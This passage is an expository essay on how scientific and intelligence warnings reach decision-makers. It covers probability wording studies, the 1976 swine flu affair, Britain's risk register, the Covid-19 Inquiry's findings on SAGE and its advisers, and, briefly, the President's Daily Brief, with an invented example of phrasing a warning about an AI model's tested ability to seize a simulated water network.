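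When a number in brackets follows a probability phrase, the phrase may be unnecessary. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes a study in which 1,202 people read an invented intelligence forecast about the survival of 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the probability as a phrase from NATO's scale, a numerical range, or both. Among readers who had first seen the full scale, about 40 per cent of those given only the phrase chose a best estimate within NATO's range. About 69 per cent did so when given the range, with or without the phrase.

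Many readers given only words could barely tell "likely" from "unlikely", and the median estimates for both were close to 50 per cent. About 23 per cent of these readers answered exactly 50, compared with 2.6 per cent of those who saw only a numerical range. Some may have meant "I don't know". Readers who responded the same way to a warning about a rare danger could mistake a 3 per cent chance for an even one.

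Another solution is to redefine the official terms for probability. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from the meanings people already gave to the terms. Readers understood these better than the scales of the US National Intelligence Council, UK Defence Intelligence or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Such scales would reduce misunderstandings, but a better definition of "unlikely" still could not distinguish a 1 in 100 danger from a 1 in 10,000 one.

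The usual objection to stating probabilities as numbers is that leaders will trust them too much. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this objection on 407 national security officials, mostly US military officers, and 3,017 people online. In the first experiment, participants read about proposed actions, such as a raid to rescue hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others that the chance was 65 per cent. They all then rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

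Where numbers had a clear effect, they made people more cautious. Online participants who saw numbers supported the actions less, by 0.45 of a point on average. Among 208 officials who considered three kinds of action, the overall difference was only 0.10 and could easily have been chance. Another 199 officials considered only the rescue. Their average support for it was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while their support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The researchers point out that more caution is not always better, since sometimes the right choice is to act on incomplete information.

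These results apply only partly to warnings. The officials were deciding whether to take a risk, whereas a leader who hears a warning usually has to decide whether to use resources to avoid one. In the rescue story, the least likely outcome, the accidental wounding or killing of civilians, had a 35 per cent chance. Nobody had to react to a figure like 0.5 per cent, which a reader might see as close to zero.

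Numbers did cause trouble for people who had to produce them. In the second experiment, participants estimated the chances that 35 statements about foreign policy were true. Officials who answered in percentages did 14 per cent worse, on a standard measure of error, than those who chose from a list of phrases. Using percentages led them to give more answers near 0 and 100. The difference came mostly from the weakest estimators, and was not significant among those who were better than average.

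Most officials are overconfident even in subjects close to their work. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on more than 60,000 estimates by 1,894 officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence did noticeably better.

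These were quick answers to survey questions, many about facts such as NATO's share of world defence spending, so they don't justify multiplying every 10 per cent warning by three. An engineer who has modelled a dam for a year is not guessing in the same way. But the officials who receive the engineer's report are making quick judgements, and one who feels sure that the engineer has only a 10 per cent chance of being right should probably be less sure.

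The choice of words or numbers also affects how people judge the expert later. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that forecasters who gave an event a low probability kept more credibility with numbers than with words if the forecast proved inaccurate, but less if it proved accurate. A scientist who gives a number for the chance of a rare disaster may therefore seem slightly less credible than one who uses words if the disaster never happens, but more credible if it does.

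Experts may also prefer vague words because they want to sway the leader. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the adviser could exaggerate because the leader had no way to check. Vague words allow a milder exaggeration, since "substantial" is hard to call false. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) found that people used words strategically when they wanted to persuade. In one of their experiments, academic researchers described the size of economic effects to government policymakers. An aide can prevent some of this by asking the expert, "What number do you mean?"

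In January 1976, amid dissatisfaction with the intelligence reaching the White House, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began stating likelihoods as percentages in two of its main products, according to the CIA. The National Intelligence University paper records that the agency added letters to show confidence in the sources, and it later ended the trial. Friedman and colleagues note that by 2015 the agency's guidance did not condone percentages for likelihood. Weeks after the trial began, a warning about influenza went up through the US health department without any odds.

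### Swine flu, 1976

Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician and public health researcher, reconstructed this case in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). Joseph Califano, who became secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare the year after the warning, had asked them to find out what went wrong.

In early February 1976 a young army recruit, Private David Lewis, died of influenza at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Laboratories found that he and several others had a virus related to one carried by pigs, and many scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918. Thirteen men fell ill, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught the virus. The strain was new to almost everyone under fifty. It did not appear to be spreading outside the base.

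On 10 March the government's advisory committee on immunisation met at the Center for Disease Control in Atlanta. Its members thought a pandemic was possible and agreed that the country should be able to vaccinate everyone. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, was wary of putting a foreign substance into 200 million bodies without good reason. He mildly raised the idea of making the vaccine and stockpiling it until the virus appeared elsewhere, but the group did not pursue it.

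The centre's director, David Sencer, then wrote an action memo, a paper that sets out options for a superior to approve. He warned of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the coming winter and recalled that the 1918 pandemic had killed 450,000 Americans. He recommended a federal programme to vaccinate the whole population, at a cost of about $134 million, and urged a quick decision because manufacturers needed eggs in which to grow the virus. Kent had tried to ban phrases like "strong possibility", but Sencer was unlikely to know this because Kent's essay stayed confidential until 1993.

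On 15 March, David Mathews, secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, passed the warning on in a note to James Lynn, the president's budget director. Mathews wrote that there was evidence there "will be" a major epidemic that autumn, and that projections showed the virus would kill a million Americans in 1976. He had turned a possible epidemic into a forecast and treated the deaths of 1918 as the number to expect.

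The experts had never said this. They reportedly put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent in private, so by far the most likely outcome was that no pandemic would come. Nobody asked them for their odds, and the memo did not give any.

Mathews's sentence mentioned a million deaths but left out both the chance of a pandemic and the chance that it would be as deadly as the one in 1918. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had killed far fewer people. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert gave a pandemic a 10 per cent chance and, if it came, a one-in-five chance of matching 1918. The chance of a million deaths would then be 2 per cent.

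After hearing the proposal from his staff, President Gerald Ford asked to meet outside scientists, and met them on 24 March. They included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed rival polio vaccines. Ford asked for a show of hands in favour of the programme, and the hands went up. He invited anyone with doubts to see him alone afterwards, but no one came. That day he told the country there was a "very real possibility" of an epidemic and asked Congress for $135 million.

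Ford's public words were closer to Sencer's than to Mathews's, so the certainty in Mathews's note did not reach the public, but Ford's aides had been told of it when they prepared the decision. Ford had tested the advice more than many leaders would have, by calling in outsiders and inviting dissent. But the show of hands revealed only whether the scientists supported the plan. A scientist who thought the chance of a pandemic was 2 per cent and one who thought it was 20 per cent could both have raised a hand.

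Congress approved the money in April. Over the summer one manufacturer made vaccine from the wrong strain, and trials showed that a single dose did not protect children well. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against claims. Then an illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia, raising fears that swine flu had arrived. In August, Congress made the government liable for claims in place of the manufacturers. The illness turned out to be what is now called Legionnaires' disease.

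Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people had died after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Several states paused their programmes, although investigators found no link to the vaccine. In November doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among recently vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people. No swine flu epidemic occurred, and later studies put the added risk of the syndrome at about one case for every 100,000 vaccinated people.

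A 10 per cent chance of a pandemic in a population with little immunity could well justify warning leaders and making a vaccine. But Sencer should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to give it, because injections could harm healthy people and could wait for evidence that the virus was spreading. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised the memo for tying the two decisions together and leaving no point at which to reconsider. Stating the odds in the memo would have made it easier to see why such a point was necessary.

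In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Neustadt and the historian Ernest May drew on Alexander's hesitation to suggest asking any adviser which new facts, arriving by what date, would change their mind. The scientists of March 1976 could have answered that several months without a case outside Fort Dix would sharply lower their estimate of the odds.

### How a risk gets onto a government's list

A warning is more likely to persist between emergencies if it is on an official list. Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which ministers and officials use to plan for emergencies. The 2023 edition of the register covers 89 risks and draws more directly on the classified document than earlier editions did.

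Each risk belongs to a department, such as the health department for pandemics. Its officials gather evidence and write a reasonable worst-case scenario, the most severe version of the risk that planners consider plausible enough to prepare for. They leave out versions they consider extremely unlikely. Specialists from inside and outside government then review the scenario and its scores. A scientist who sees a new danger therefore has to convince a department, which will take on work and perhaps cost if it agrees.

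The likelihood score is the chance that the reasonable worst case, not just any version of the event, will happen within a fixed period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards. It is two years for malicious acts such as terrorism, partly because intentions change quickly. The five bands are below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, and above 25. Each boundary is five times the one below it, so the three lowest bands fall within the single category that British analysts call a "remote chance".

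Experts who think in yearly chances have to convert them to five-year chances. If an engineer tells the department that a dam has a "1 per cent" chance of failing, without adding "a year", the department could score the chance at about one-fifth of its true value, because a 1 per cent chance each year is a 4.9 per cent chance over five years.

Officials also score impact from 1 to 5, combining effects under seven headings, including human welfare, the economy, essential services and the environment. For deaths, each limit is again five times the one below, and the top band starts above 1,000, so an event that kills 2,000 people gets the same mark for deaths as one that kills 800,000. The 2023 pandemic scenario, in which half the population falls ill, 4 per cent of those need hospital care and 2.5 per cent die, would kill up to about 840,000. Readers have to turn from the grid to the description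 to see how much worse a pandemic would be than other events.

The choice of scenario affects both the likelihood score and the harm score. If officials imagine the dam failing at night, in winter, with the reservoir full, the harm goes up and the likelihood goes down. If they imagine a partial failure on a summer afternoon, the reverse happens. Neither scenario is wrong, but a single dot on the grid doesn't show that officials could have chosen another.

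### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Covid-19 showed what can happen when planners rely on a single scenario. The register's 2017 edition listed the severe scenario and the unfamiliar kind of virus in separate entries. It gave pandemic influenza a worst case of up to 750,000 deaths, and emerging infectious diseases, such as a new coronavirus, a worst case of up to 100 deaths.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 1 report, published in July 2024, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country's main plan was an influenza strategy from 2011. Planners assumed that a new flu would spread too fast to stop, so they focused on coping with illness and death and did little to prepare measures to prevent infections, such as mass testing and tracing. That approach suited the flu they expected, but it left ministers with few prepared options when a coronavirus arrived in early 2020.

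Exercises revealed some of the gaps. In February 2016, Exercise Alice covered the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome, and participants discussed quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment. In October that year, Exercise Cygnus simulated a severe influenza pandemic and showed that the UK's plans and capacity could not meet the demands. It produced 22 lessons, and by June 2020 officials considered eight of them fully addressed. Cygnus was also a warning to ministers and officials, but its effect faded afterwards.

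Hallett recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range for each kind of risk. She also criticized the advice ministers got for not offering a broad enough range of scientific opinion and policy options. A range of scenarios takes longer to write, and a minister who has ten minutes for pandemics may prefer one scenario to five. But the planning assumptions that failed in 2020 were more about how the disease would spread than how many people it would kill, and one extreme number could not have exposed that weakness.

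AI has a less definite place in this system. The 2023 register describes it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that builds up gradually, and mentions harmful misinformation among its possible effects. Neither that edition nor the January 2025 one gives AI its own scored scenario, and in July 2025 the government put chronic risks, including AI, in a separate analysis. An expert who fears that an AI system might cause a sudden disaster therefore has no scored AI scenario to correct, and may do better to take the evidence to the department responsible for a related risk, such as a cyber attack on essential services, and argue that it has become more likely.

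### One finding stated four ways

In this invented example, a government laboratory tests Model K, an AI system that a company plans to release for anyone to download. In a simulation of a water company's computer network, the model takes control of the pumps without human help in 6 of 40 attempts. The simulated network has no security staff to stop it. The laboratory asks specialists in water systems and cybercrime what this result could mean outside the test, and has to explain it to a minister.

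A vague warning, such as "There is a serious possibility that Model K could enable attacks on critical infrastructure," is hard to act on. The minister's staff might take "serious possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent, as Kent's colleagues did. They also can't tell whether an attack would interrupt a website or a city's water, or whether "could" refers to this year or the next decade.

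The warning "Model K has a 2 per cent chance of causing a major water outage" is less exact than it looks, because it doesn't tell the minister what period it covers, what counts as major, or how high the chance would be if the company never released the model. An aide may also think that 98 per cent is a comfortable margin and leave the warning out of the minister's papers.

A third version gives only the worst case: "Model K could leave millions of people without water for weeks." This will get attention once, but the minister can't use it to rank the danger against others, because officials could write a similar sentence about a solar storm or a drought. If a year passes and nobody attacks the water supply, the warning will look like a false alarm, even though nobody said how likely an attack was.

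The full version takes about 145 words:

> If the company releases Model K as planned, we estimate a chance of about 2 per cent (range 1 to 4) that someone will use it within 12 months to cut off water to more than 100,000 people for over a week. Without the release, we put the chance at about 0.5 per cent. Such an outage would close hospitals and schools and would probably kill some elderly and sick people. We have low confidence in these figures, which means that the true chance could be well above or below our range, not that the danger is small. Our test network had no defenders, so we will repeat the test with defenders by 1 March. We expect to raise our estimate to about 5 per cent if the model still succeeds and to lower it to about 1 per cent if it fails.

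The minister can now see that the release would make the outage about four times as likely, and that better evidence will arrive on a known date. Staff can also check whether the figures are consistent. Suppose the laboratory's estimate is 2 per cent now, and will rise to 5 if the model beats the defenders or fall to 1 if it does not. That implies about a one-in-four chance that the model will beat them, because a quarter of 5 plus three-quarters of 1 is 2. If the laboratory thinks the chance is even, its estimate today should be 3 per cent.

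The laboratory explains "low confidence" because Irwin and Mandel found that readers mix up confidence and probability. It also gives its range in figures instead of using a word like "remote", and it puts likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as the American directive requires.

Someone will probably shorten the message, so its writers can choose in advance the one sentence they most want kept. It should make sense alone, so that a private secretary with no room for more can copy it whole. For example, "If the company releases Model K, there is about a 2 per cent chance that, within a year, an attacker will use it to cut off water to more than 100,000 people for over a week, four times the chance without the release."

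## Warning through a chief scientific adviser

In Britain, scientific warnings usually reach ministers through either the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who advises the prime minister and the Cabinet, or the Chief Medical Officer for England, who advises them on health. In January 2020 colleagues told the holders of both posts that a new coronavirus in China was likely to spread around the world. Britain went into lockdown on 23 March. A public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, has since traced what happened to the warning in between through its hearings and reports.

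### Two advisers and one committee

*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) describes the posts of Chief Scientific Adviser and Chief Medical Officer. The Chief Scientific Adviser reports to the Cabinet Secretary and ranks with the permanent secretaries who run departments. Patrick Vallance, a clinical academic, held the post from April 2018 to March 2023, under four prime ministers. Most departments also have a chief scientific adviser. Chris Whitty, an epidemiologist, became Chief Medical Officer in October 2019 and was also the health department's chief scientific adviser until August 2021. A virologist who wrote to both of his offices in early 2020 would therefore have been writing to the same person.

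In an emergency the Chief Scientific Adviser chairs SAGE, with the Chief Medical Officer as co-chair if the danger is to health. SAGE has no permanent members. For Covid-19, Vallance and Whitty chose the first scientists in consultation with officials, looking for people who had worked on earlier epidemics such as Ebola. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Smaller groups did much of the work. SPI-M-O compared epidemic models from several university teams, SPI-B dealt with behaviour, and NERVTAG, a committee of the health department, assessed new respiratory viruses.

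Department officials listen to SAGE's debates, and the secretariat then writes minutes that give the group's view as a single statement. The two chairs approve the minutes, which are then shared across government. In early 2020 SAGE reported to COBR, the emergency committee of ministers and officials. Vallance and Whitty also briefed the prime minister in person.

The single statement dates from the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response, recommended that governments receive one rounded statement of the science. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer during Covid-19, defended the practice to the Inquiry. He said that a prime minister given a range of opinions would ask the advisers which one to listen to, and then decide on one person's view. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, thought agreeing a text added two days at most.

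Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh who sat on SPI-M-O, thought that the practice left ministers with too few options, because minority views did not always reach them. Whitty accepted that this was a potential weakness, but pointed out that he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, and that officials had heard the debates for themselves. But a spoken briefing helps only the people who are there or who see a note of it, and Hallett doubted whether the officials generally felt able to challenge the minutes. SAGE graded its confidence in its statements only occasionally, and Whitty told the Inquiry that it should have graded each one from the beginning.

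Hundreds of scientists contributed to SAGE, but Whitty and Vallance were its only contact with decision-makers, and they were careful not to report back what ministers had said. This protected the scientists from political pressure but left them unable to tell whether a warning had reached ministers. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

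Vallance also often had to explain scientific ideas to ministers many times. His notes from 2020 describe Boris Johnson, the prime minister, as "clearly bamboozled" in May and as unable to grasp doubling times in July. Other ministers struggled too. Doubling times matter a great deal in a warning about an epidemic, because if infections double every three and a half days, a fortnight's delay means sixteen times as many. A minister who expects the number of new cases each day to stay the same over that fortnight will see much less reason to hurry.

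### Broker or advocate

An adviser who has a minister's attention must also decide how far to push. Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, set out four roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). Suppose an engineer thinks a dam may fail. As a pure scientist, the engineer publishes the river data and leaves the minister to find it. As a science arbiter, the engineer answers the minister's factual questions, such as how high the river has ever risen. As an issue advocate, the engineer urges the minister to lower the reservoir. As an honest broker, the engineer sets out the minister's options, such as lowering the reservoir, moving the town or doing nothing, and the probable results of each.

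Pielke thought each role had its place. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants the same thing and the facts settle what to do, so experts need only answer questions. When people disagree about aims, or the facts are very uncertain, experts have to choose between advocating and brokering. He objected most to experts who promote a policy while claiming only to report the science.

In *The art of science advice to government* (2014), Peter Gluckman, chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister from 2009 to 2018, favoured brokering evidence over campaigning for policies. He wanted advisers to report to the top, be open about the limits of the evidence, and inform policy without making it. They also need the trust of the public, the press and politicians of all parties. An adviser who campaigns for one policy risks losing the trust of its opponents, who may be in government when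 the next danger comes.

Brokering has a drawback when the danger is rare and severe, because a minister who receives five options in an even tone may not realise that the adviser is frightened. An adviser who answers only the minister's questions may do worse, since ministers rarely ask about dangers they haven't heard of.

In the United States the science adviser is much closer to the leader's political staff than in Britain. The adviser usually directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Congress created in 1976, and needs Senate approval for that post. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members come mostly from universities and companies, writes reports for the president. These arrangements depend heavily on the president's interest. Richard Nixon abolished an earlier council in 1973 after some of its members had publicly opposed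 his plans, and Donald Trump went almost two years of his first term without a confirmed director of the office. A British adviser normally stays on when the prime minister changes, but may have to work harder to get the prime minister's attention.

Advisers can also reassure too much, as the BSE Inquiry found in its 2000 report on "mad cow disease". In 1989 a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood told the British government that the disease was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. For years, officials and ministers repeated the reassurance and largely neglected the warning. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. That disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain. The BSE Inquiry concluded that the government had not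 lied, because it had believed the risk was remote. But it had been so anxious to prevent an alarmist reaction that it had campaigned to reassure people, and the public felt betrayed.

### From Edinburgh to COBR, January 2020

In about the second week of January 2020, on or near the 8th, Woolhouse read a report from the health authority in Wuhan and thought it contained evidence that a pandemic was already under way. He told a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he wanted to check this with people he trusted before alerting officials. On 21 January he wrote to Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. When Woolhouse asked him to say plainly whether the virus would spread worldwide, Farrar answered, "It will. It probably already has."

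Farrar thought people without symptoms were spreading the virus. In 2003 health officials had stopped SARS, a closely related virus, by isolating people who showed symptoms, but that would not work this time if many carriers had none. Woolhouse did not yet know whether Farrar was right. The next day SAGE held its first meeting on the virus, as a precaution.

By Saturday 25 January Woolhouse had done a calculation that he said his undergraduates could manage on a pocket calculator. He used the World Health Organization's central estimates that each infected person would infect two others and that 4 per cent of those infected would die. He estimated that almost half the population would catch the virus in about a year, that the country's death rate would at least double, and that the health system would be completely overwhelmed. He stressed that this estimate was not a worst case. In a population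 of about 67 million, it would mean roughly 1.3 million deaths, on top of the 600,000 or so in an ordinary year.

The weakest figure was the 4 per cent fatality rate, the number of deaths divided by the number of infections. Nobody could yet count mild infections, so the true rate might be much lower. Woolhouse remembered that early estimates for swine flu had been far too high for this reason. The estimate for Covid-19 eventually fell to about 1 per cent. At that rate his calculation gives about 330,000 deaths. He had overstated the danger fourfold, but the conclusion that the government should start preparing would have been the same.

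Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, replied within about an hour that he fully agreed and that he and Farrar had said the same to Vallance and Whitty the night before. So by 24 January the two most senior advisers had heard the warning directly from two scientists who sat on SAGE.

Woolhouse wrote that Saturday to Catherine Calderwood, Scotland's Chief Medical Officer, whom he had first contacted on 21 January and barely knew. She thanked him in one line and said she had shared his message with colleagues and would discuss it on Monday. On Sunday he sent her three scenarios: countries might contain the virus, it might be little worse than a bad flu season, or it might do what he had described the day before.

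The health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired a COBR meeting on Wednesday 29 January. Vallance reported limited evidence of transmission without symptoms. Whitty said that either the virus would stay within China or a pandemic would reach Britain. He called the second outcome plausible, though it might take weeks to months. He said the reasonable worst case was similar to the one for pandemic influenza and had a 10 per cent chance of happening, although SAGE had not agreed the figure.

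A warning had therefore gone from a few epidemiologists to a meeting of ministers in little more than a week, with a probability of 10 per cent attached. The published influenza scenario involved up to 750,000 deaths, so one chance in ten was an extremely serious risk. But the 10 per cent applied only to the worst case, and Woolhouse told the Inquiry that he had thought a pandemic of some kind far more likely. The lawyer questioning him had compared the 10 per cent with his general level of concern, and a busy minister could easily have done the same. An aide translating the figure into the official British terms for probability would have written "highly unlikely".

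On 31 January Woolhouse told Calderwood that the epidemic in Scotland could match or exceed the worst case planned for influenza and could overwhelm hospitals within two to three months of taking off. He gave no figure of his own and said in capital letters that this was not a prediction. He told the Inquiry that he could not be anywhere near certain what would happen, but was "100% confident" that the government should be paying attention. He advocated no particular policy and asked only that officials start preparing, which an honest broker could also do.

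### The lost month

Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, her statement on the day of publication. All four UK governments knew by then that up to 80 per cent of people would catch the virus in the worst case, but none sped up its preparations enough.

The minutes are part of the explanation. Woolhouse knew that Farrar and Ferguson were as worried as he was, but he could not see their concern in their committee's minutes. Medley told the Inquiry that during February he and others on SAGE came to think the virus would probably overwhelm the National Health Service, and the minutes did not reflect this either. Woolhouse said in defence of the minutes that the evidence became firmer over the month. Even so, ministers who relied on them would have thought the scientists were less worried than they were.

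The scientists were still using the worst-case scenario for influenza, although Woolhouse repeatedly told SPI-M-O that it was not severe enough. He suspected that people also remembered 2009, when scientists had overestimated the danger of swine flu, and thought the scientists were raising another false alarm.

Meanwhile the health department was telling the rest of government that it could cope. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* blames "misleading assurances" from the department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports Hallett's finding that Hancock gave No.10 and the Cabinet Office a false impression of the department's ability to handle its role. The department's permanent secretary, Chris Wormald, did not correct it. These assurances probably did more damage than any softening of the science, because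 a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe sounds much less urgent when the department responsible for dealing with it says it is ready.

Farrar also described friction between Vallance and Whitty in his book *Spike* (2021), from which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published extracts. He wrote that they differed over whether to wait or to act, and that an apparent absence of political leadership made the tension worse. The two advisers told the Inquiry that they had agreed on the vast majority of occasions and had explained any disagreements to ministers. Their account of their own relationship may be more reliable because Farrar was outside government, but his point about leadership is easier to check. Johnson did not attend the first five COBR meetings on the virus. He spoke to Whitty about it on 28 February and first chaired a COBR meeting on it on 2 March, almost six weeks after SAGE first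 met.

In early March SPI-M-O spent little time modelling a lockdown. John Edmunds, a member, said he had not been sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. By 13 March it was clear that Britain had several times more cases than advisers had thought, and that the plan to slow the spread might not keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. On 16 March the government asked people to avoid social contact and to stay at home if anyone in the household was ill. The mandatory lockdown followed a week later. During this period the government set up new ministerial committees, and Vallance said it became less clear how scientific advice was reaching them.

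### Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast

The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services, so the same warning had to reach three more sets of ministers. SAGE's organisers invited Wales's chief scientific adviser, Peter Halligan, to the first meetings, but he did not attend because health was outside his remit. Rob Orford, the Welsh adviser on health, asked on 5 February why only Halligan had been invited. Orford first attended on 11 February, by which time Wales had missed the first three weeks of SAGE's work.

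Public Health Wales, the agency that manages outbreaks in Wales, normally spoke to ministers only through the Chief Medical Officer. Mark Drakeford, then first minister, told the Inquiry that he could not rule out that a more direct route would have changed what his government did.

Northern Ireland depended on even fewer people. Nobody summarised SAGE's papers for its ministers until Ian Young, the health department's chief scientific adviser, set up a group to do so on 27 April. He had been on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March. Michael McBride, the Chief Medical Officer, also helped to manage the department, and told the Inquiry that this was almost like wearing two hats. Small governments will always have few experts, but this one got all its scientific advice from one department, and nobody outside that department was in a position to question the advice.

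### Groupthink or a lack of instructions

In *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date*, published in October 2021, the House of Commons health and science committees concluded that Britain's slow and gradual approach in early 2020 was a deliberate policy that official scientific advisers had proposed and ministers had accepted. The committees saw a degree of groupthink in this agreement and thought it had made Britain less open to the measures other countries were taking. They ranked the early decisions on lockdown, and the advice behind them, among the country's worst public health failures.

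Hallett found that SAGE had given high-quality advice at extreme speed, but that the government had never clearly explained its aims to the group. Vallance said that ministers often asked questions too detailed for the evidence to answer, while other scientists complained that the questions were vague. Ministers also said they were "following the science", or something similar, at 15 of the 30 press conferences held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Whitty thought the phrase could mislead people, because ministers rightly weighed economic and social matters too. Hallett found that it hid ministers' responsibility for their decisions and might have contributed to the abuse that some scientists received.

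Some evidence supports each view. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, thought that a few people from two London institutions dominated SPI-M-O and that a broader group would have given more robust advice. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to choose experts who were already known. But groupthink is a poor description of late January, when several members were privately more alarmed than the committee's minutes suggested. It fits early March better. Edmunds said that he and his colleagues were then guessing what ministers would accept, which supports Hallett. If most of them guessed the same way, it would have looked like groupthink to an outsider.

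The government could have prevented this by stating its aims, but the scientists did not have to wait for that. An honest broker in Pielke's sense would have included a lockdown in the list of options in February, along with its costs, and left any decision to reject it to ministers. Hallett similarly suggested that advisers should offer decision-makers a range of options in future emergencies. She favoured keeping the single statement, but wanted the minutes to give the group's level of confidence and explain the causes of any uncertainty.

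### A lockdown one week earlier

Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that it might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the measures of 16 March had come sooner. The report's best-known estimate is that a lockdown one week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. Ferguson and colleagues had used modelling to estimate a 48 per cent reduction in first-wave deaths. The Inquiry's staff applied that percentage to the actual number of deaths, which the two figures imply was about 48,000.

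In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry about how it had presented this result. The regulator's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* explains that Ferguson had moved both the advisory measures and the lockdown forward by a week. The 23,000 figure is therefore for advisory measures on 9 March followed by a lockdown on 16 March. A lockdown on 16 March with nothing before it would presumably have prevented fewer deaths, because people would have kept mixing freely the week before. Such estimates also depend on how people would have behaved, and Ferguson told the Inquiry that very few models try to predict changes in behaviour.

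The regulator also objected to the wording. In the main text of its report, the Inquiry wrote that an earlier lockdown "could have" saved this number of lives, but in the executive summary it wrote that modelling had "established" this. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's press announcement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), used the phrase "modelling shows". In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted that "established" was too definitive and attributed it to condensing an 800-page report. He added that the researchers had not made the assumption about advisory measures clear in their paper, and that Hallett based her conclusion about timing on all the evidence, not on one model.

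Hallett's staff asked for more candour about uncertainty in SAGE's minutes, but lost some of that candour when they shortened their own report. They had years to write it and no emergency to deal with, so a SAGE secretariat that has to produce minutes in a day or two is at least as likely to make the same mistake.

### The government's response

Five of the report's 19 recommendations concern scientific advice. Hallett called for an independent Chief Medical Officer in Northern Ireland, invitations to SAGE for all devolved governments from the start of an emergency, and a register of experts expanded through open calls for applications. She also recommended that governments publish advice and minutes promptly and give scientists proper terms of appointment, including pay when the work takes them away from their jobs.

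In its response of 25 March 2026, the UK Government (2026) said it broadly agreed. The chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will now be invited to observe SAGE from the outset, as will their chief medical officers when the emergency affects public health and concerns their governments. This should prevent a repeat of what happened to Wales. The Government Office for Science already kept a register of experts and will update how it selects them during 2026, but open calls for applications are a longer-term ambition.

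Ministers gave themselves discretion over publishing SAGE's advice. Its papers and minutes will appear "as and when appropriate", and the government may withhold advice if it thinks release could cause harm. In 2020 SAGE's advice was not public until 29 May, so for the first four months outside scientists could not check whether the minutes conveyed how worried its members were.

None of the five recommendations covers how minutes express confidence, the options that scientists put to ministers, or feedback to SAGE on what became of its advice. Hallett raised all three in the text of her report, but the government's response concentrates on the formal recommendations. The government says officials have passed the other findings to policy teams for consideration.

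## Warning through intelligence briefings

In late January 2020, while Vallance and Whitty were briefing British ministers on the new coronavirus, American intelligence officers were writing about it for President Donald Trump in the President's Daily Brief. The Brief also covers coups, missile tests and assassination plots, so it had limited space for the virus, whereas SAGE deals with one emergency at a time.

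### Getting into the brief

The 9/11 Commission found that each brief in 2001 held six to eight short articles and that CIA staff chose the subjects. That is roughly 2,000 articles a year. Thomas Fingar, who supervised the brief in George W. Bush's second term, told Treverton that this was too few for each CIA analyst to contribute even one a year.

Many briefing articles present a new piece of secret information with a few paragraphs of context. Others answer a question the president has asked, or one the briefer thinks the president would like to ask. An analyst who has watched a danger grow for a year, but has no new report that week and no question to answer, has a weaker case for including an article.

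Late in Bush's presidency, an analyst could spend most of a week getting one article for the brief through review. Editors usually write the headline. Richard Armitage, Bush's first deputy secretary of state, called the brief "one of the most dangerous things known to man", partly because a president might remember a misleading headline and little else. Joshua Bolten, Bush's chief of staff in the second term, complained that analysts sometimes drew a large conclusion from one small piece of evidence without explaining the steps in between. This made it hard for Bush to tell what they knew from what they were guessing.

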